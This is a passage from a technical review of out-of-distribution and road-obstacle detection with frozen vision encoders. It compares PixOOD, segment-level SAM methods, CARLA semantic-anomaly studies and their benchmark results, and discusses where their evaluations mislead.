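over the class's $N$ training patches $x_i$. Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance. The weights $w_{ik}$ add up to 1 for each patch and are largest for the closest vectors. Each vector also has a learned scale $\beta_k$, so a vector in a sparse area can cover more ground. The term $\log \beta_k$ keeps the scales from growing without limit, which would otherwise reduce the loss to zero.

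PixOOD clusters patches with a variant of k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to its closest centre and minimises the squared distances. PixOOD uses plain distances instead, so isolated outliers affect the centres less. It also spreads each patch's weight over several centres early in training and concentrates it on the closest ones later. If a centre ends up representing very few patches, the software moves it to a randomly chosen training patch.

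For each class, a new patch now has a pair of numbers $z$, its logit and its distance to the closest vector. As in GROOD, the decision depends on the ratio of a Gaussian fitted to the familiar pairs, $p(z \mid I)$, to a very broad one, $p(z \mid O)$. PixOOD accepts the patch as familiar if

$$r(z) = \frac{p(z \mid I)}{p(z \mid O)} > \mu .$$

The threshold $\mu$ follows from a Neyman-Pearson task. The engineer limits how many familiar patches the method may reject, and within that limit the method should accept as few unfamiliar patches as possible. The Neyman-Pearson lemma proves that no rule does this better than a threshold on the ratio. This result assumes that the two densities are correct, but real obstacles may not follow the broad Gaussian.

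In practice, the broad Gaussian is almost constant over the region where familiar patches lie. The ratio then depends almost entirely on $D$, the Mahalanobis distance between $z$ and the centre of the familiar pairs. In two dimensions, a share $e^{-D^2/2}$ of a Gaussian lies further out than $D$. PixOOD's novelty score is one minus the share of familiar patches that a threshold at this point would reject, or roughly

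$$s = 1 - e^{-D^2/2} .$$

A patch at $D = 2.45$ scores 0.95, meaning only 5 percent of familiar patches are more unusual. Reducing each patch to two numbers also avoids the usual difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance, because the matrix has only three distinct entries and Cityscapes provides millions of patches.

An engineer can therefore set the threshold without any examples of anomalies. But the chosen rate may be optimistic, because Vojíř and colleagues calibrate the score on the same training images they use to fit the classifier and the vectors. Patches from new images of familiar streets will probably lie a little further from the vectors and cause more false alarms.

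### What the road region contributes

Vojíř and colleagues describe a revised version of PixOOD in a 2026 journal paper and test the method's parts one at a time. They averaged the results over three road-anomaly datasets and counted only pixels in the road region. The distance to the closest vector, used alone, had an AP of 81.1 and an FPR95 of 5.7 percent. The classifier's highest class probability had an AP of 73.9 and an FPR95 of 6.9 percent. The full method had an AP of 94.8 and an FPR95 of 1.6 percent.

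The two scores complement each other, as they do in cDNP. But the 94.8 also depends on which classes PixOOD counts as familiar, a choice unrelated to DINOv2. In that test, it counted only road and sidewalk. The next table gives its results in the road region with other choices of familiar classes.

| Classes that count as familiar | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 90.8 | 2.1 |
| Road and sidewalk | 94.8 | 1.6 |
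| All 19, using the class with the lowest novelty score | 72.9 | 13.8 |
| All 19, using the most likely class | 78.7 | 12.5 |
| All 19, with one joint model | 87.1 | 3.6 |

PixOOD can mistake a patch of a crate for wall or lorry when all 19 classes count as familiar. If only road and sidewalk count as familiar, it just has to distinguish the crate from road surface. It would then also flag an ordinary car, but this has little effect on its score because the evaluation ignores everything outside the road region.

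The list of classes may also explain part of the rise from 81.1 and 73.9 to 94.8. A classifier's highest probability is normally taken over all its classes. If the two single scores used all 19, it is fairer to compare them with the last three rows, where the full method scores between 72.9 and 87.1. The full method could then be worse than the distance alone, depending on how it combines the classes.

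Shoeb and colleagues criticise the benchmarks on similar grounds in their survey of road-obstacle detection. They note that once the road region is known, the task is close to separating foreground from background. A vehicle would need another network to find the road, and if that network excluded the crate from the road region, PixOOD would never score it.

Within the road region, describing each class in more detail improves AP more than the new clustering algorithm does. AP was 88.1 with one mean per class. With up to 200 vectors, it was 93.0 using a soft version of k-means and 94.1 using the new algorithm. Using 1,000 vectors raised it to 94.8. Enlarging the feature map before scoring, to get finer detail, added 2.7 points.

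### PixOOD beside other detectors

Vojíř and colleagues submitted PixOOD to the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, where its competitors use quite different methods. RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, a segmenter that proposes whole regions and then classifies each one. DaCUP learns to reconstruct the appearance of the road and flags what it can't reconstruct. NFlowJS trains on artificial outliers from a generative model. Some versions also train on objects from other photo collections, a practice called outlier exposure.

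The table covers RoadObstacle21 and a filtered version of Lost and Found, both restricted to the road region. Region F1 measures how well the flagged regions match whole obstacles. A dash marks a missing result.

| Detector | Anomalies in training | RoadObstacle21: AP | FPR95 | Region F1 | Lost and Found: AP | FPR95 | Region F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | None | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
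| RbA | None | 87.9 | 3.3 | 50.4 | – | – | – |
| DaCUP | None | 81.5 | 1.1 | 46.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 51.1 |
| cDNP | None | 72.7 | 1.4 | – | – | – | – |
| NFlowJS | Synthetic | 85.6 | 0.4 | 50.4 | 89.3 | 0.7 | 61.8 |
| UNO | Synthetic | 89.0 | 0.6 | 76.3 | – | – | – |
| UNO | Outlier exposure | 93.2 | 0.2 | 77.7 | – | – | – |
| RbA | Outlier exposure | 95.1 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |

Among the listed detectors that train without anomalies, PixOOD has the highest AP on both datasets. RbA with outlier exposure has a clear lead on RoadObstacle21, but PixOOD beats it on Lost and Found, so outlier exposure doesn't reliably produce a better detector of real objects.

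PixOOD does worse at capturing whole obstacles. UNO without outlier exposure has almost the same AP on RoadObstacle21, but its region F1 is 76, compared with 51 for PixOOD. Vojíř and colleagues explain that PixOOD scores patches without modelling how they fit together, which leaves holes in large objects.

Shoeb and colleagues also trained an ordinary Cityscapes segmenter with a DINOv2 encoder and scored each pixel by its largest logit. On RoadObstacle21, its AP was 42.7. A version trained with outlier exposure reached 81.5 but lost about two percentage points of segmentation accuracy. PixOOD reached 88.9 with the same family of encoder and no outlier exposure. A DINOv2 encoder alone is therefore not enough for good detection, and much of PixOOD's result comes from its scoring method and its restricted list of classes.

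PixOOD's most impressive result is that it performed almost as well on Indian street scenes when trained on Cityscapes as when trained on Indian images. The ISSU benchmark tests detectors under both conditions. On the road region of its static images, PixOOD's AP was 93.1 after Indian training and 92.3 after Cityscapes training, while the AP of RbA with outlier exposure fell from 95.8 to 76.1.

We would hope for this result from a general-purpose encoder, but the short class list may again explain part of it, since road surfaces probably differ less between the two countries than buildings and vehicles do. With one joint model of all 19 classes, PixOOD fell from 79.7 to 74.2, slightly below RbA. It still had far fewer false positives after Cityscapes training, with an FPR95 of 20 percent compared with 69 percent for RbA.

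### Which comparisons with cDNP are fair

PixOOD and cDNP each have a headline AP of 88.9, but on different tests. PixOOD's score is from RoadObstacle21, where only the road region is evaluated. On RoadAnomaly21, where the whole image is evaluated, cDNP scores 88.9 and PixOOD's best version scores 86.0.

On RoadObstacle21, PixOOD leads cDNP by 16 points. PixOOD uses DINOv2 features where cDNP uses a segmenter's own, but it also treats fewer classes as familiar than cDNP, which includes all 19. With all 19 classes, PixOOD scores 74.7 using the most likely class and 82.6 using the joint model, so its shorter class list accounts for between 6 and 14 of the 16 points. The rest could come from DINOv2's training, a larger network, a finer feature map or the scoring rule, and no experiment separates their effects.

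The comparison between PROWL and cDNP is even less informative, because the two methods seem to have been tested on different images. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues list cDNP at 79.8 and PROWL at 75.3. The cDNP score is for its smaller network, ViT-S, on the 60 images of the original RoadAnomaly. Galesso and colleagues' larger ViT-B version reached 85.6 on those images. PROWL's score apparently comes from the ten public validation images of RoadAnomaly21.

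Even on the same images, a detector's score can change greatly depending on which pixels are evaluated. EAM, another detector built on Mask2Former, trained without outlier exposure, has an AP of 89 on the original RoadAnomaly when only road pixels count and 69 over the whole image.

Galesso and colleagues compared frozen DINO features with a segmenter's features, and DINO scored about 17 points lower. This is the only test here that makes such a comparison while keeping the type and size of network, the distance score and the evaluation labels the same. The segmenter was trained on Cityscapes labels, starting from weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, whereas DINO was trained without labels. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from the ImageNet labels.

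An engineer could run the missing experiment fairly simply by computing cDNP's distance score on a frozen DINOv2 network, then training that same network on Cityscapes and computing the score again. Vojíř and colleagues did something similar for boats by letting DINOv2's weights change while training PixOOD's classifier, and the benchmark's overall score rose from 73.9 to 76.9. But obstacles were a labelled class in that dataset, so the improvement is mostly evidence of better ordinary segmentation.

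The best choice of frozen encoder also seems to depend on whether the task is to score pixels or whole frames. According to Shoeb and colleagues' survey, DINOv2 features modelled unfamiliar objects better than those of CLIP or of Swin, a transformer trained with labels, in work on a detector called UEM. In the whole-frame benchmark by Keser and colleagues, CLIP usually beat DINOv2. Both findings may be right, since DINOv2, unlike CLIP, is trained with a loss on individual patches. UEM also trains on outlier examples, which could teach it to use information that a plain distance would miss.

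### Scoring segments instead of patches

Patch scores tend to produce fragmented detections. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring whole segments. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever lies at a given point in an image. SAM is a frozen encoder but not a self-supervised one in DINOv2's sense, because it learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images.

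The software prompts SAM with a regular grid of points and discards poor masks, duplicates and anything outside the road region. For each remaining mask, it takes a vector of 2,048 numbers from the part of SAM that draws the masks. Shoeb and colleagues chose this part over the image encoder because it also contains information about the prompt, which they consider critical for finding an object's boundary.

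This method needs examples of obstacles. Its two reference sets contain 10,000 vectors from free road and 10,000 from labelled obstacles, all recorded by a test vehicle in cities and on highways. A segment counts as an obstacle if

$$\frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{free}}(x)} \geq 1 .$$

The argument for using a ratio is that a density model of free road alone may give a high density to something that isn't road. With two models, a roll of carpet only has to resemble the obstacles in the reference set more than it resembles road to count as an obstacle, even if it isn't very similar to any of them.

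The value 1 is a threshold, and quite a low one for a rare event, although Shoeb and colleagues present the method as needing no manual threshold. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a segment is an obstacle equal this ratio multiplied by the prior odds. If one segment in 1,000 is an obstacle, a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability at 0.1 percent. Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overestimates how likely obstacles are and accept this for the sake of safety.

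A nearest-neighbour method was the best of three ways to estimate the two densities. It compares a segment's average cosine similarity to its five closest obstacles with its average similarity to its five closest pieces of free road. On RoadObstacle21 it reached an AP of 92.0, and Gaussian mixtures reached 91.9. Normalizing flows separated the training data best but reached only 77.1 on the test data, a sign of overfitting. In the whole-frame benchmark, a flow gave the best results with Grounding DINO, so the best density model seems to depend on the features and the amount of data.

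The nearest-neighbour version had a region F1 of 78.4 on RoadObstacle21 and 72.6 on Lost and Found, compared with 50.8 and 44.4 for PixOOD. The two methods had close AP scores, with PixOOD slightly ahead on Lost and Found. The higher F1 probably comes more from working with whole regions than from SAM's features, because UNO also works with regions and has a similar F1 on RoadObstacle21.

An obstacle that falls between the grid points may get no segment, and the method then treats it as road. On Lost and Found, this happens to more than 5 percent of the obstacles, so the detector can't reach the 95 percent detection rate that FPR95 requires. Shoeb and colleagues leave the FPR95 entry blank, and the later survey lists it as 100 percent. PROWL also misses any obstacle that CutLER fails to outline, but these misses don't affect its false positive rate if that rate was measured at the best detection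 rate PROWL reached.

### Factory methods in a driving simulator

Genilotti and colleagues' AD4AD benchmark tests how much the method and the encoder each contribute. It uses a version of AnoVox, a dataset from the CARLA driving simulator, with 1,850 frames from ten road scenes. About 15 percent of the frames contain an unexpected object. The eight methods tested learn only from normal frames. SuperSimpleNet, which creates synthetic anomalies by altering features, had the lowest or joint lowest pixel AP with every encoder.

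The benchmark covers two convolutional encoders, WideResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, and two sizes of the transformer DeiT. The next table compares pixel AP (from 0 to 1) for five of the methods with WideResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, two encoders that need similar amounts of memory.

| Method | How it scores a patch | WideResNet-50 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Distance to the closest stored patch | 0.09 | 0.02 |
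| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance, with a separate Gaussian for each position in the frame | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| FastFlow | Normalizing flow | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| STFPM | Difference between a frozen network and a student trained to imitate it | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| CFA | Distance after training an adapter on the frozen features | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The transformer improves the results of PaDiM, FastFlow and STFPM, but CFA and PatchCore do worse with it. CFA with the convolutional network has the highest pixel AP in the table, and PatchCore is the method most similar to cDNP. Galesso and colleagues found that transformer features suit distance scoring much better, but that finding may therefore not extend to networks that were not trained on street scenes.

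Dinomaly kept its pixel AP of 0.66 when the much smaller DeiT-Tiny replaced DeiT-Small. Genilotti and colleagues suggest that self-supervised features explain this, but DeiT was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so the result doesn't support their explanation.

PaDiM's lead over PatchCore fits Genilotti and colleagues' explanation that PatchCore does worse because it ignores position. A grey patch is normal at the bottom of the frame, where the road is, but may be strange higher up. Position is probably more useful in the simulator than in real traffic, because with only ten scenes the normal test frames may closely resemble the training frames. Even in the simulator, Dinomaly sometimes flagged the wrong area where the road curved, which Genilotti and colleagues attribute to the change in perspective. It also tended to miss very small or distant objects.

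## What frozen encoders miss and where they raise false alarms

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

A stop sign printed on a billboard looks much like a real one, and billboards are common beside roads, so only the combination is unusual. Teslas have braked for such a sign, and one treated traffic lights on the back of a truck as working signals. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DINOv2 embeddings can reveal scenes like these. The paper calls them semantic anomalies, but "misplaced objects" is a clearer name because "semantic shift" usually means new kinds of object.

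The scenes come from the CARLA simulator. Some show stop signs on billboards or trucks carrying traffic lights, and others show objects missing from the reference images, such as robots. The smallest DINOv2 network turns each frame into 256 patch embeddings. The reference set contains patches from a few nominal scenes, meaning ones the vehicle handles safely. Each new patch gets a score based on its cosine similarity to the closest stored patch.

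A variant scores whole objects. The object detector OWLv2 draws boxes around objects, SAM 2 (the successor to SAM) outlines the object in each box, and the method averages the patch embeddings inside each outline. Both versions can use a filter that deletes small flagged areas. Ronecker and colleagues compared both versions with the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text.

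Each table cell gives the percentage of anomalies detected, followed by the percentage of ordinary frames with a false alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

| Method | All scenes | Novel objects | Traffic lights on trucks | Stop signs on billboards | F1, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 36 / 49 | 57 / 48 | 37 / 55 | 4 / 41 | 0.32 |
| Patches, filtered | 36 / 36 | 57 / 33 | 37 / 38 | 4 / 33 | 0.36 |
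| Object masks | 37 / 27 | 31 / 23 | 47 / 27 | 6 / 28 | 0.40 |
| Object masks, filtered | 44 / 17 | 37 / 18 | 54 / 17 | 17 / 11 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 33 / 3 | 62 / 8 | 30 / 6 | 12 / 3 | 0.47 |

Without the filter, patch scoring detects 57 percent of novel objects but only 4 percent of stop signs on billboards, and it raises a false alarm on 49 percent of ordinary frames. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that patch scoring mainly responds to visual novelty. The nominal scenes contain billboards and traffic lights but no robots. When a Cybertruck carried traffic lights, patch scoring flagged only the truck; the reference set contained no Cybertrucks.

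Nearest-patch scoring suits misplaced objects poorly because it judges each patch separately. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define a scene as anomalous if it contains a pair of objects $o_i$ and $o_j$ with

$$R(o_i, o_j) \notin \mathcal{C} ,$$

where $R$ is the relation between the two objects and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of relations that are valid in traffic. Trucks and traffic lights are both ordinary, but "carried on" is not a valid relation between them. Looking up each patch in a memory bank never tests $R$. The embeddings could still contain some of this information, because DINOv2's attention layers pass information between patches, so a stop sign on a billboard might get a different embedding from one on a post. At a detection rate of 4 percent, any such difference was apparently too small to stand out from the variation among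 ordinary patches.

Averaging over object masks detects misplaced objects better than comparing individual patches, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose ordinary trucks have the embedding (1, 0) and ordinary traffic lights have (0, 1). Every patch of a truck carrying traffic lights matches something in the reference set perfectly. But if one mask covers equal parts of both, the average embedding is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to either. In the experiment, masks raised the detection rate for these trucks from 37 to 47 percent, and the filter raised it to 54 percent.

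For novel objects, masks lowered the detection rate from 57 to 31 percent, or to 37 with the filter. Averaging can dilute the most unusual part of an object. The method also depends on OWLv2 to find the object first, and OWLv2 made frequent mistakes on CARLA's artificial images. It sometimes drew several boxes around one streetlight, and SAM 2 then split the streetlight into fragments that looked anomalous.

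The scoring formula printed in the paper doesn't match the rest of its description. It gives the whole frame a score of

$$s = -\max_{i,j,k} \cos\left(e^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\right) ,$$

where $e^{(j)}$ is patch $j$ of the new frame and $e_i^{(k)}$ is patch $k$ of reference image $i$. Because the maximum also runs over $j$, the score depends only on the frame's best-matching patch. If 255 patches match at 0.95 and one patch of a robot matches at 0.30, the frame scores −0.95, as it would without the robot. The text and the heat maps describe a separate score for each patch, which means dropping the maximum over $j$ and giving the robot's patch −0.30. The method couldn't locate anomalies otherwise, so the formula is probably a slip. A frame score normally relies on the worst-matching patches, as in AnomalyDINO and *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026).

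A few wrongly flagged patches are enough to cause false alarms on half of all ordinary frames. If the method flagged each ordinary patch independently with probability $p$, the share of frames with at least one flagged patch would be $1 - (1-p)^{256}$. This reaches 0.49 when $p$ is 0.0026, or about one patch in 380. Real errors cluster, so the true rate per patch is probably higher. Ronecker and colleagues trace many of the false alarms to unusual buildings and vegetation that their small reference set barely covers. The filter reduces false alarms to 36 percent of ordinary frames without losing any detections, but on a real road it might also discard the detection of a small hazard such as a brick.

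The filtered object-mask version has a higher F1 than GPT-4o, 0.51 to 0.47, but it isn't necessarily the better monitor because it raised false alarms on 17 percent of ordinary frames, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4o. The F1 scores understate this difference because, judging by the reported rates, about a third of the test frames contained an anomaly. If only one frame in 100 did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give GPT-4o an F1 of 0.15 and the object-mask version 0.05.

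In another respect, the test was probably harder for the embeddings, because Ronecker and colleagues count a detection only if its location overlaps the true anomaly by at least 30 percent (intersection over union), whereas GPT-4o only had to classify the frame. In one case GPT-4o flagged the right frame because the truck carrying traffic lights seemed badly aligned, not because of the lights. The overlap rule would also explain how patch scoring could detect 4 percent of the stop signs while raising alarms on 41 percent of ordinary frames. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current vision-language models.

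Frozen patch features show the same weakness on factory images. Vojíř and colleagues report that PixOOD misses switched cables and missing pill labels because each part still looks normal up close. *Flownomaly* (2026), another method based on DINOv2, produces an almost empty anomaly map for a cable with swapped wires. The problem is therefore not limited to simulated images or small reference sets. A larger reference set could even make it worse by providing more close matches for each part.

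Vision-language models can account for how objects relate. Brusnicki and colleagues had such a model describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately before assessing the scene as a whole. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting labels, some of which people had corrected. This model detected 90.8 percent of the anomalies in real driving images. These anomalies include unusual road surfaces and weather, so the figure is not directly comparable with the CARLA results.

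A monitor could detect every misplaced object and still miss whether the car reacted correctly. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) point out that a car should drive past a stop sign on a billboard but stop for a fire hose lying across its lane. A novelty score computed from the frame alone is the same whether the car brakes or not. Adejumo and colleagues show a vision-language model the video up to a point before the car's response, ask what the car should do, and compare the answer with what it does. This method was right on 83.0 percent of 235 generated clips, compared with 74.5 percent when the same model judged the whole clip in one step. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. It took a median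 of 47 seconds per clip, which is far too slow for a warning on the road.

### Obstacles smaller than a patch

When an obstacle fills only part of a patch, the patch's embedding also reflects the road around it. In Ronecker and colleagues' set-up, each patch covers about 0.4 percent of the frame. The average obstacle in Lost and Found covers 0.08 percent, so it would fill about a fifth of a patch. If plain road had the embedding (1, 0), the obstacle had (0, 1), and the two mixed in proportion to area, this patch's embedding would be (0.8, 0.2), and its cosine similarity to plain road would be 0.97. Real embeddings don't mix this simply, but a small obstacle will often cause only a small change. Genilotti and colleagues suspect that coarse patches explain why their best method missed tiny and distant objects.

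Enlarging the image spreads each obstacle over more patches. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on OSDaR-AR, which contains 1,800 railway images with artificial obstacles added. They ran PixOOD with the smallest DINOv2 network, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, and with a small DINOv3 network, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. The table gives AP and FPR95 over the whole image, in percent, along with patch counts calculated from the image sizes.

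| Longer side of the image | DINOv2: patches | DINOv2: AP / FPR95 | DINOv3: patches | DINOv3: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 10,624 | 43.6 / 30.1 | 8,064 | 56.8 / 29.8 |
| 896 pixels | 2,624 | 46.8 / 31.6 | 2,016 | 24.9 / 45.6 |
| 640 pixels | 1,305 | 39.5 / 37.4 | 1,000 | 10.6 / 56.4 |

DINOv3 outperforms the other encoder at the highest resolution but does much worse than it at the lowest. De Martino and colleagues attribute this to DINOv3's larger patches. An obstacle 60 pixels wide in the original photograph is about 44 pixels wide at the highest resolution, or almost three DINOv3 patches. At the lowest resolution it is 16 pixels wide, the width of one patch, so unless it lines up with the grid, it shares every patch it touches with the background.

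However, patch size can't be the whole explanation. At 896 pixels, DINOv3 divides the image into 2,016 patches, more than the 1,305 that DINOv2 has at 640, yet its AP is almost 15 points lower. DINOv2 itself does slightly better at 896 pixels than at 1,792. Fewer patches cover the anomaly at 896 pixels than at 1,792, although de Martino and colleagues say there are more. The higher resolution may do worse because ordinary gravel is harder to recognise when each patch covers a smaller piece of the scene.

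*Flownomaly* also casts doubt on patch size as the only cause. On factory images, a DINOv3 network with 7 billion parameters does no better than the largest DINOv2, even when a larger input gives it the same grid of 48 by 48 patches. The two encoders seem to differ in other ways that affect performance, and the better choice also depends on the images. On the road region of Lost and Found at full resolution, de Martino and colleagues found an AP of 87.5 for DINOv2 and 78.9 for DINOv3.

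PixOOD's feature upsampling is a partial remedy. Doubling the resolution of the feature map provides most of the gain, raising AP from 92.1 to 94.2 on the road region in Vojíř and colleagues' tests. Upsampling interpolates between neighbouring embeddings, so it can sharpen an obstacle's outline but can't recover an obstacle that hardly affected any embedding.

### Alarms away from the road

PixOOD's best results cover only the road region, and most of a camera frame lies outside it. De Martino and colleagues also scored whole frames from Lost and Found, counting every pixel without an obstacle label as ordinary. With DINOv2, AP fell from 87.5 to 0.2 percent, and FPR95 rose from 1.8 to 70.5 percent. They conclude that the usual evaluation is too optimistic, because a monitor in a vehicle has to process the entire image.

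Vojíř and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, but included both the road-and-sidewalk version of PixOOD and the joint model of all 19 classes. The table also includes DaCUP and a similar detector, JSR-Net.

| Detector | Road region: AP / FPR95 | Whole image: AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | 93.6 / 0.5 | 9.6 / 59.4 |
| PixOOD, joint model | 81.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 |
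| DaCUP | 89.8 / 1.5 | 1.0 / 62.6 |
| JSR-Net | 78.3 / 4.0 | 0.3 / 69.4 |

Both versions of PixOOD use the same frozen DINOv2 network and the same test images and labels, so the encoder can't have caused the difference between 9.6 and 69.4. The road-and-sidewalk score is high on buildings because they are neither road nor sidewalk. DaCUP and JSR-Net, which predate DINOv2, fail in the same way. Among the detectors in Vojíř and colleagues' comparison that train without outlier exposure, PixOOD with the joint model has the lowest FPR95 over the whole image, but it loses 12 points of AP on the road.

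de Martino and colleagues probably used the road-and-sidewalk score too, although their printed formula takes the best fit over all 19 classes. Their AP of 87.5 on the road is close to the 85.1 that Vojíř and colleagues report for road and sidewalk on a filtered version of the same dataset. With all 19 classes, Vojíř and colleagues' scores there are only 52 and 64. A score that accepts every Cityscapes class as familiar should also miss many of the children and bicycles that the full Lost and Found test set counts as obstacles.

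The false positive rates support the same conclusion. The obstacle pixels alone determine the threshold for FPR95, so it is the same for the road region and the whole frame. By Chan and colleagues' counts, 0.12 percent of the pixels belong to obstacles, 15.31 percent are ordinary road, and the other 84.57 percent normally don't enter the evaluation. The share of those other pixels that de Martino and colleagues' monitor flagged is therefore about

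$$\frac{0.705 \times 99.88 - 0.018 \times 15.31}{84.57} \approx 0.83 .$$

A score that treated buildings, trees and sky as familiar would be very unlikely to flag 83 percent of everything off the road.

Incomplete labels make the whole-frame result look even worse. de Martino and colleagues chose Lost and Found because they believed its pixel labels were complete, but Pinggera and colleagues labelled only the obstacles in detail and the free road coarsely. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the free-road label is a quadrilateral ahead of the car that doesn't follow the actual drivable area. Blum and colleagues had to add background labels before they could use the full image in Fishyscapes.

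*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) shows a wooden pallet that counts as an obstacle in front of the car but as background when it leans against a wall. The paper reports the same problem with bins, fences and poles. If the evaluation covers the whole frame, a monitor that flags the pallet in both places gets one correct detection and one false alarm.

Because obstacles are so rare, these false alarms make AP very low. A Lost and Found frame has about 2.1 million pixels, of which roughly 2,500 belong to obstacles and 1.8 million lie outside the scored road. If a tenth of the pixels outside the scored road scored higher than the obstacles, precision could not exceed 1.4 percent. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.12 percent, so de Martino and colleagues' 0.2 percent is only a little better than chance.

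Obstacles are rarer in whole Lost and Found frames than in Fishyscapes, but that explains only a small part of the gap between this 0.2 percent and the 9.6 percent AP of PixOOD's road-and-sidewalk score on Fishyscapes. Obstacles make up 0.28 percent of the labelled pixels in Fishyscapes, about 2.4 times their share of a whole Lost and Found frame. If the distribution of scores stayed the same, this difference alone could not lower an AP of 9.6 percent below about 4 percent. Differences in labelling probably account for much of the rest, since Fishyscapes excludes anything in the background that doesn't fit a Cityscapes class. The images and the size of the DINOv2 network also differ.

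PixOOD's score may add to the problem because it levels off for very unfamiliar patches. With the approximation $s = 1 - e^{-D^2/2}$, a patch at $D = 6$ scores about 0.99999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1, the same score as a patch at $D = 10$. A crate and a building can therefore tie even if one is much further from the familiar patches than the other. These ties don't matter for an alarm threshold of 0.95, but they can affect AP, which depends on the ranking.

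Lis and colleagues argue that alarms away from the road are irrelevant, because a car first works out where it can drive and then stays there. Given the true road area, their own detector had an FPR95 of 1.0 percent and an AP of 91.3 on the Fishyscapes test images. When it used a segmenter's road area instead, AP fell only to 84.8, but FPR95 rose to 99.1 percent because the segmenter had left some obstacles out of the road and the detector never examined them. Lis and colleagues consider these misses safe, since the car won't plan a path through an area that it doesn't recognise as road. This argument is good for a crate but weaker for a deer on the verge, which may step into the road a second later.

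### Encoder, reference set or scoring rule

An encoder causes errors when it gives nearly the same embedding to two things that need different scores. This may be why DINOv2 is weak on fog. For misplaced objects, the scoring rule causes at least some of the errors, since averaging the same DINOv2 embeddings over masks improved detection of traffic lights on trucks. The evidence on stop signs is less clear, because even the best embedding version found only 17 percent of them.

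An engineer could test the encoder by training a simple classifier on the DINOv2 embeddings of stop signs on posts and on billboards. If the classifier could tell new examples apart, the embeddings would contain the information needed, and a better scoring rule might use it. If it failed even with many labelled examples, the encoder would be the more likely cause. Ronecker and colleagues' test can't determine whether the encoder is at fault, because a frame of only 256 patches may also show the sign too coarsely.

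Some false alarms occur because the reference set contains nothing like the ordinary thing being scored. The best evidence comes from PixOOD's results on Indian roads. Over the whole image, the joint model had an AP of 50.5 after training on Indian images and 26.6 after training on Cityscapes. The encoder and the test images stayed the same, so the drop comes from the data used to build the rest of the monitor. On the road region, the drop was less than six points, so most of the unfamiliar scenery was probably off the road.

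Adding images doesn't prevent false alarms on content that the engineer then leaves out. *UGainS* (2023), which uses a segmenter trained on Cityscapes, gives high anomaly scores to tunnels and bridges. They appear in the training images, but Cityscapes labels them as void instead of assigning them to one of the 19 classes. PixOOD flags power cables, which also have no class of their own. A memory bank that stored every patch regardless of label would recognise such things, but it would also accept as normal any real anomalies in the void areas.

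PixOOD also discards training patches on class borders, keeping a patch only if more than 90 percent of its labels belong to one class. In use, however, it has to score every patch, including those that are half road and half kerb. The versions with a separate model for each class make consistent errors along such borders. Vojíř and colleagues attribute these errors to the step that chooses a class for each patch, and the joint model, which skips this step, makes fewer of them. The missing border patches may also contribute. The 90 percent limit gave slightly better AP on the road region than a 50 percent limit, but Vojíř and colleagues don't report the same test over the whole image, which has many more borders.

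Some alarms follow from what the monitor is meant to measure. PixOOD flags a convertible with a see-through roof, even though Cityscapes contains many cars. Vojíř and colleagues explain that the method models the appearance of the training images and doesn't treat every car as familiar.

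## Whether novelty scores predict the perception model's errors

PixOOD's alarm about a convertible helps a vehicle only if the segmenter mislabels the car. Most of the benchmarks described so far can't test this because they record which frames or pixels are unusual, not which ones a perception model gets wrong. Novelty scores look less useful in the few studies that count errors than in the detection tests.

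### Filtering Indian road images

Keser and colleagues ran perception models in one part of their benchmark, where they applied three DeepLabV3+ segmenters trained on Cityscapes to the Indian Driving Dataset. The segmenters used ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV3 encoders. The monitor was Grounding DINO with a flow, the strongest combination in their detection tests. The flow gave each image a likelihood under the Cityscapes training data, and they then scored the segmenters on the 75, 50 and 25 percent of images with the highest likelihoods.

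Each cell of the table gives mean IoU (intersection over union) followed by mean accuracy, in percent. The IoU of a class is the number of pixels that both belong to the class and receive its label, divided by the number that do either. The accuracy of a class is the share of its pixels that the segmenter labels correctly.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 / 62.8 | 45.9 / 65.1 | 34.2 / 52.3 |
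| 75 percent | 44.7 / 63.6 | 46.8 / 65.8 | 35.4 / 53.3 |
| 50 percent | 46.9 / 64.8 | 48.4 / 66.5 | 36.6 / 54.1 |
| 25 percent | 49.4 / 65.2 | 50.5 / 66.4 | 38.4 / 54.0 |

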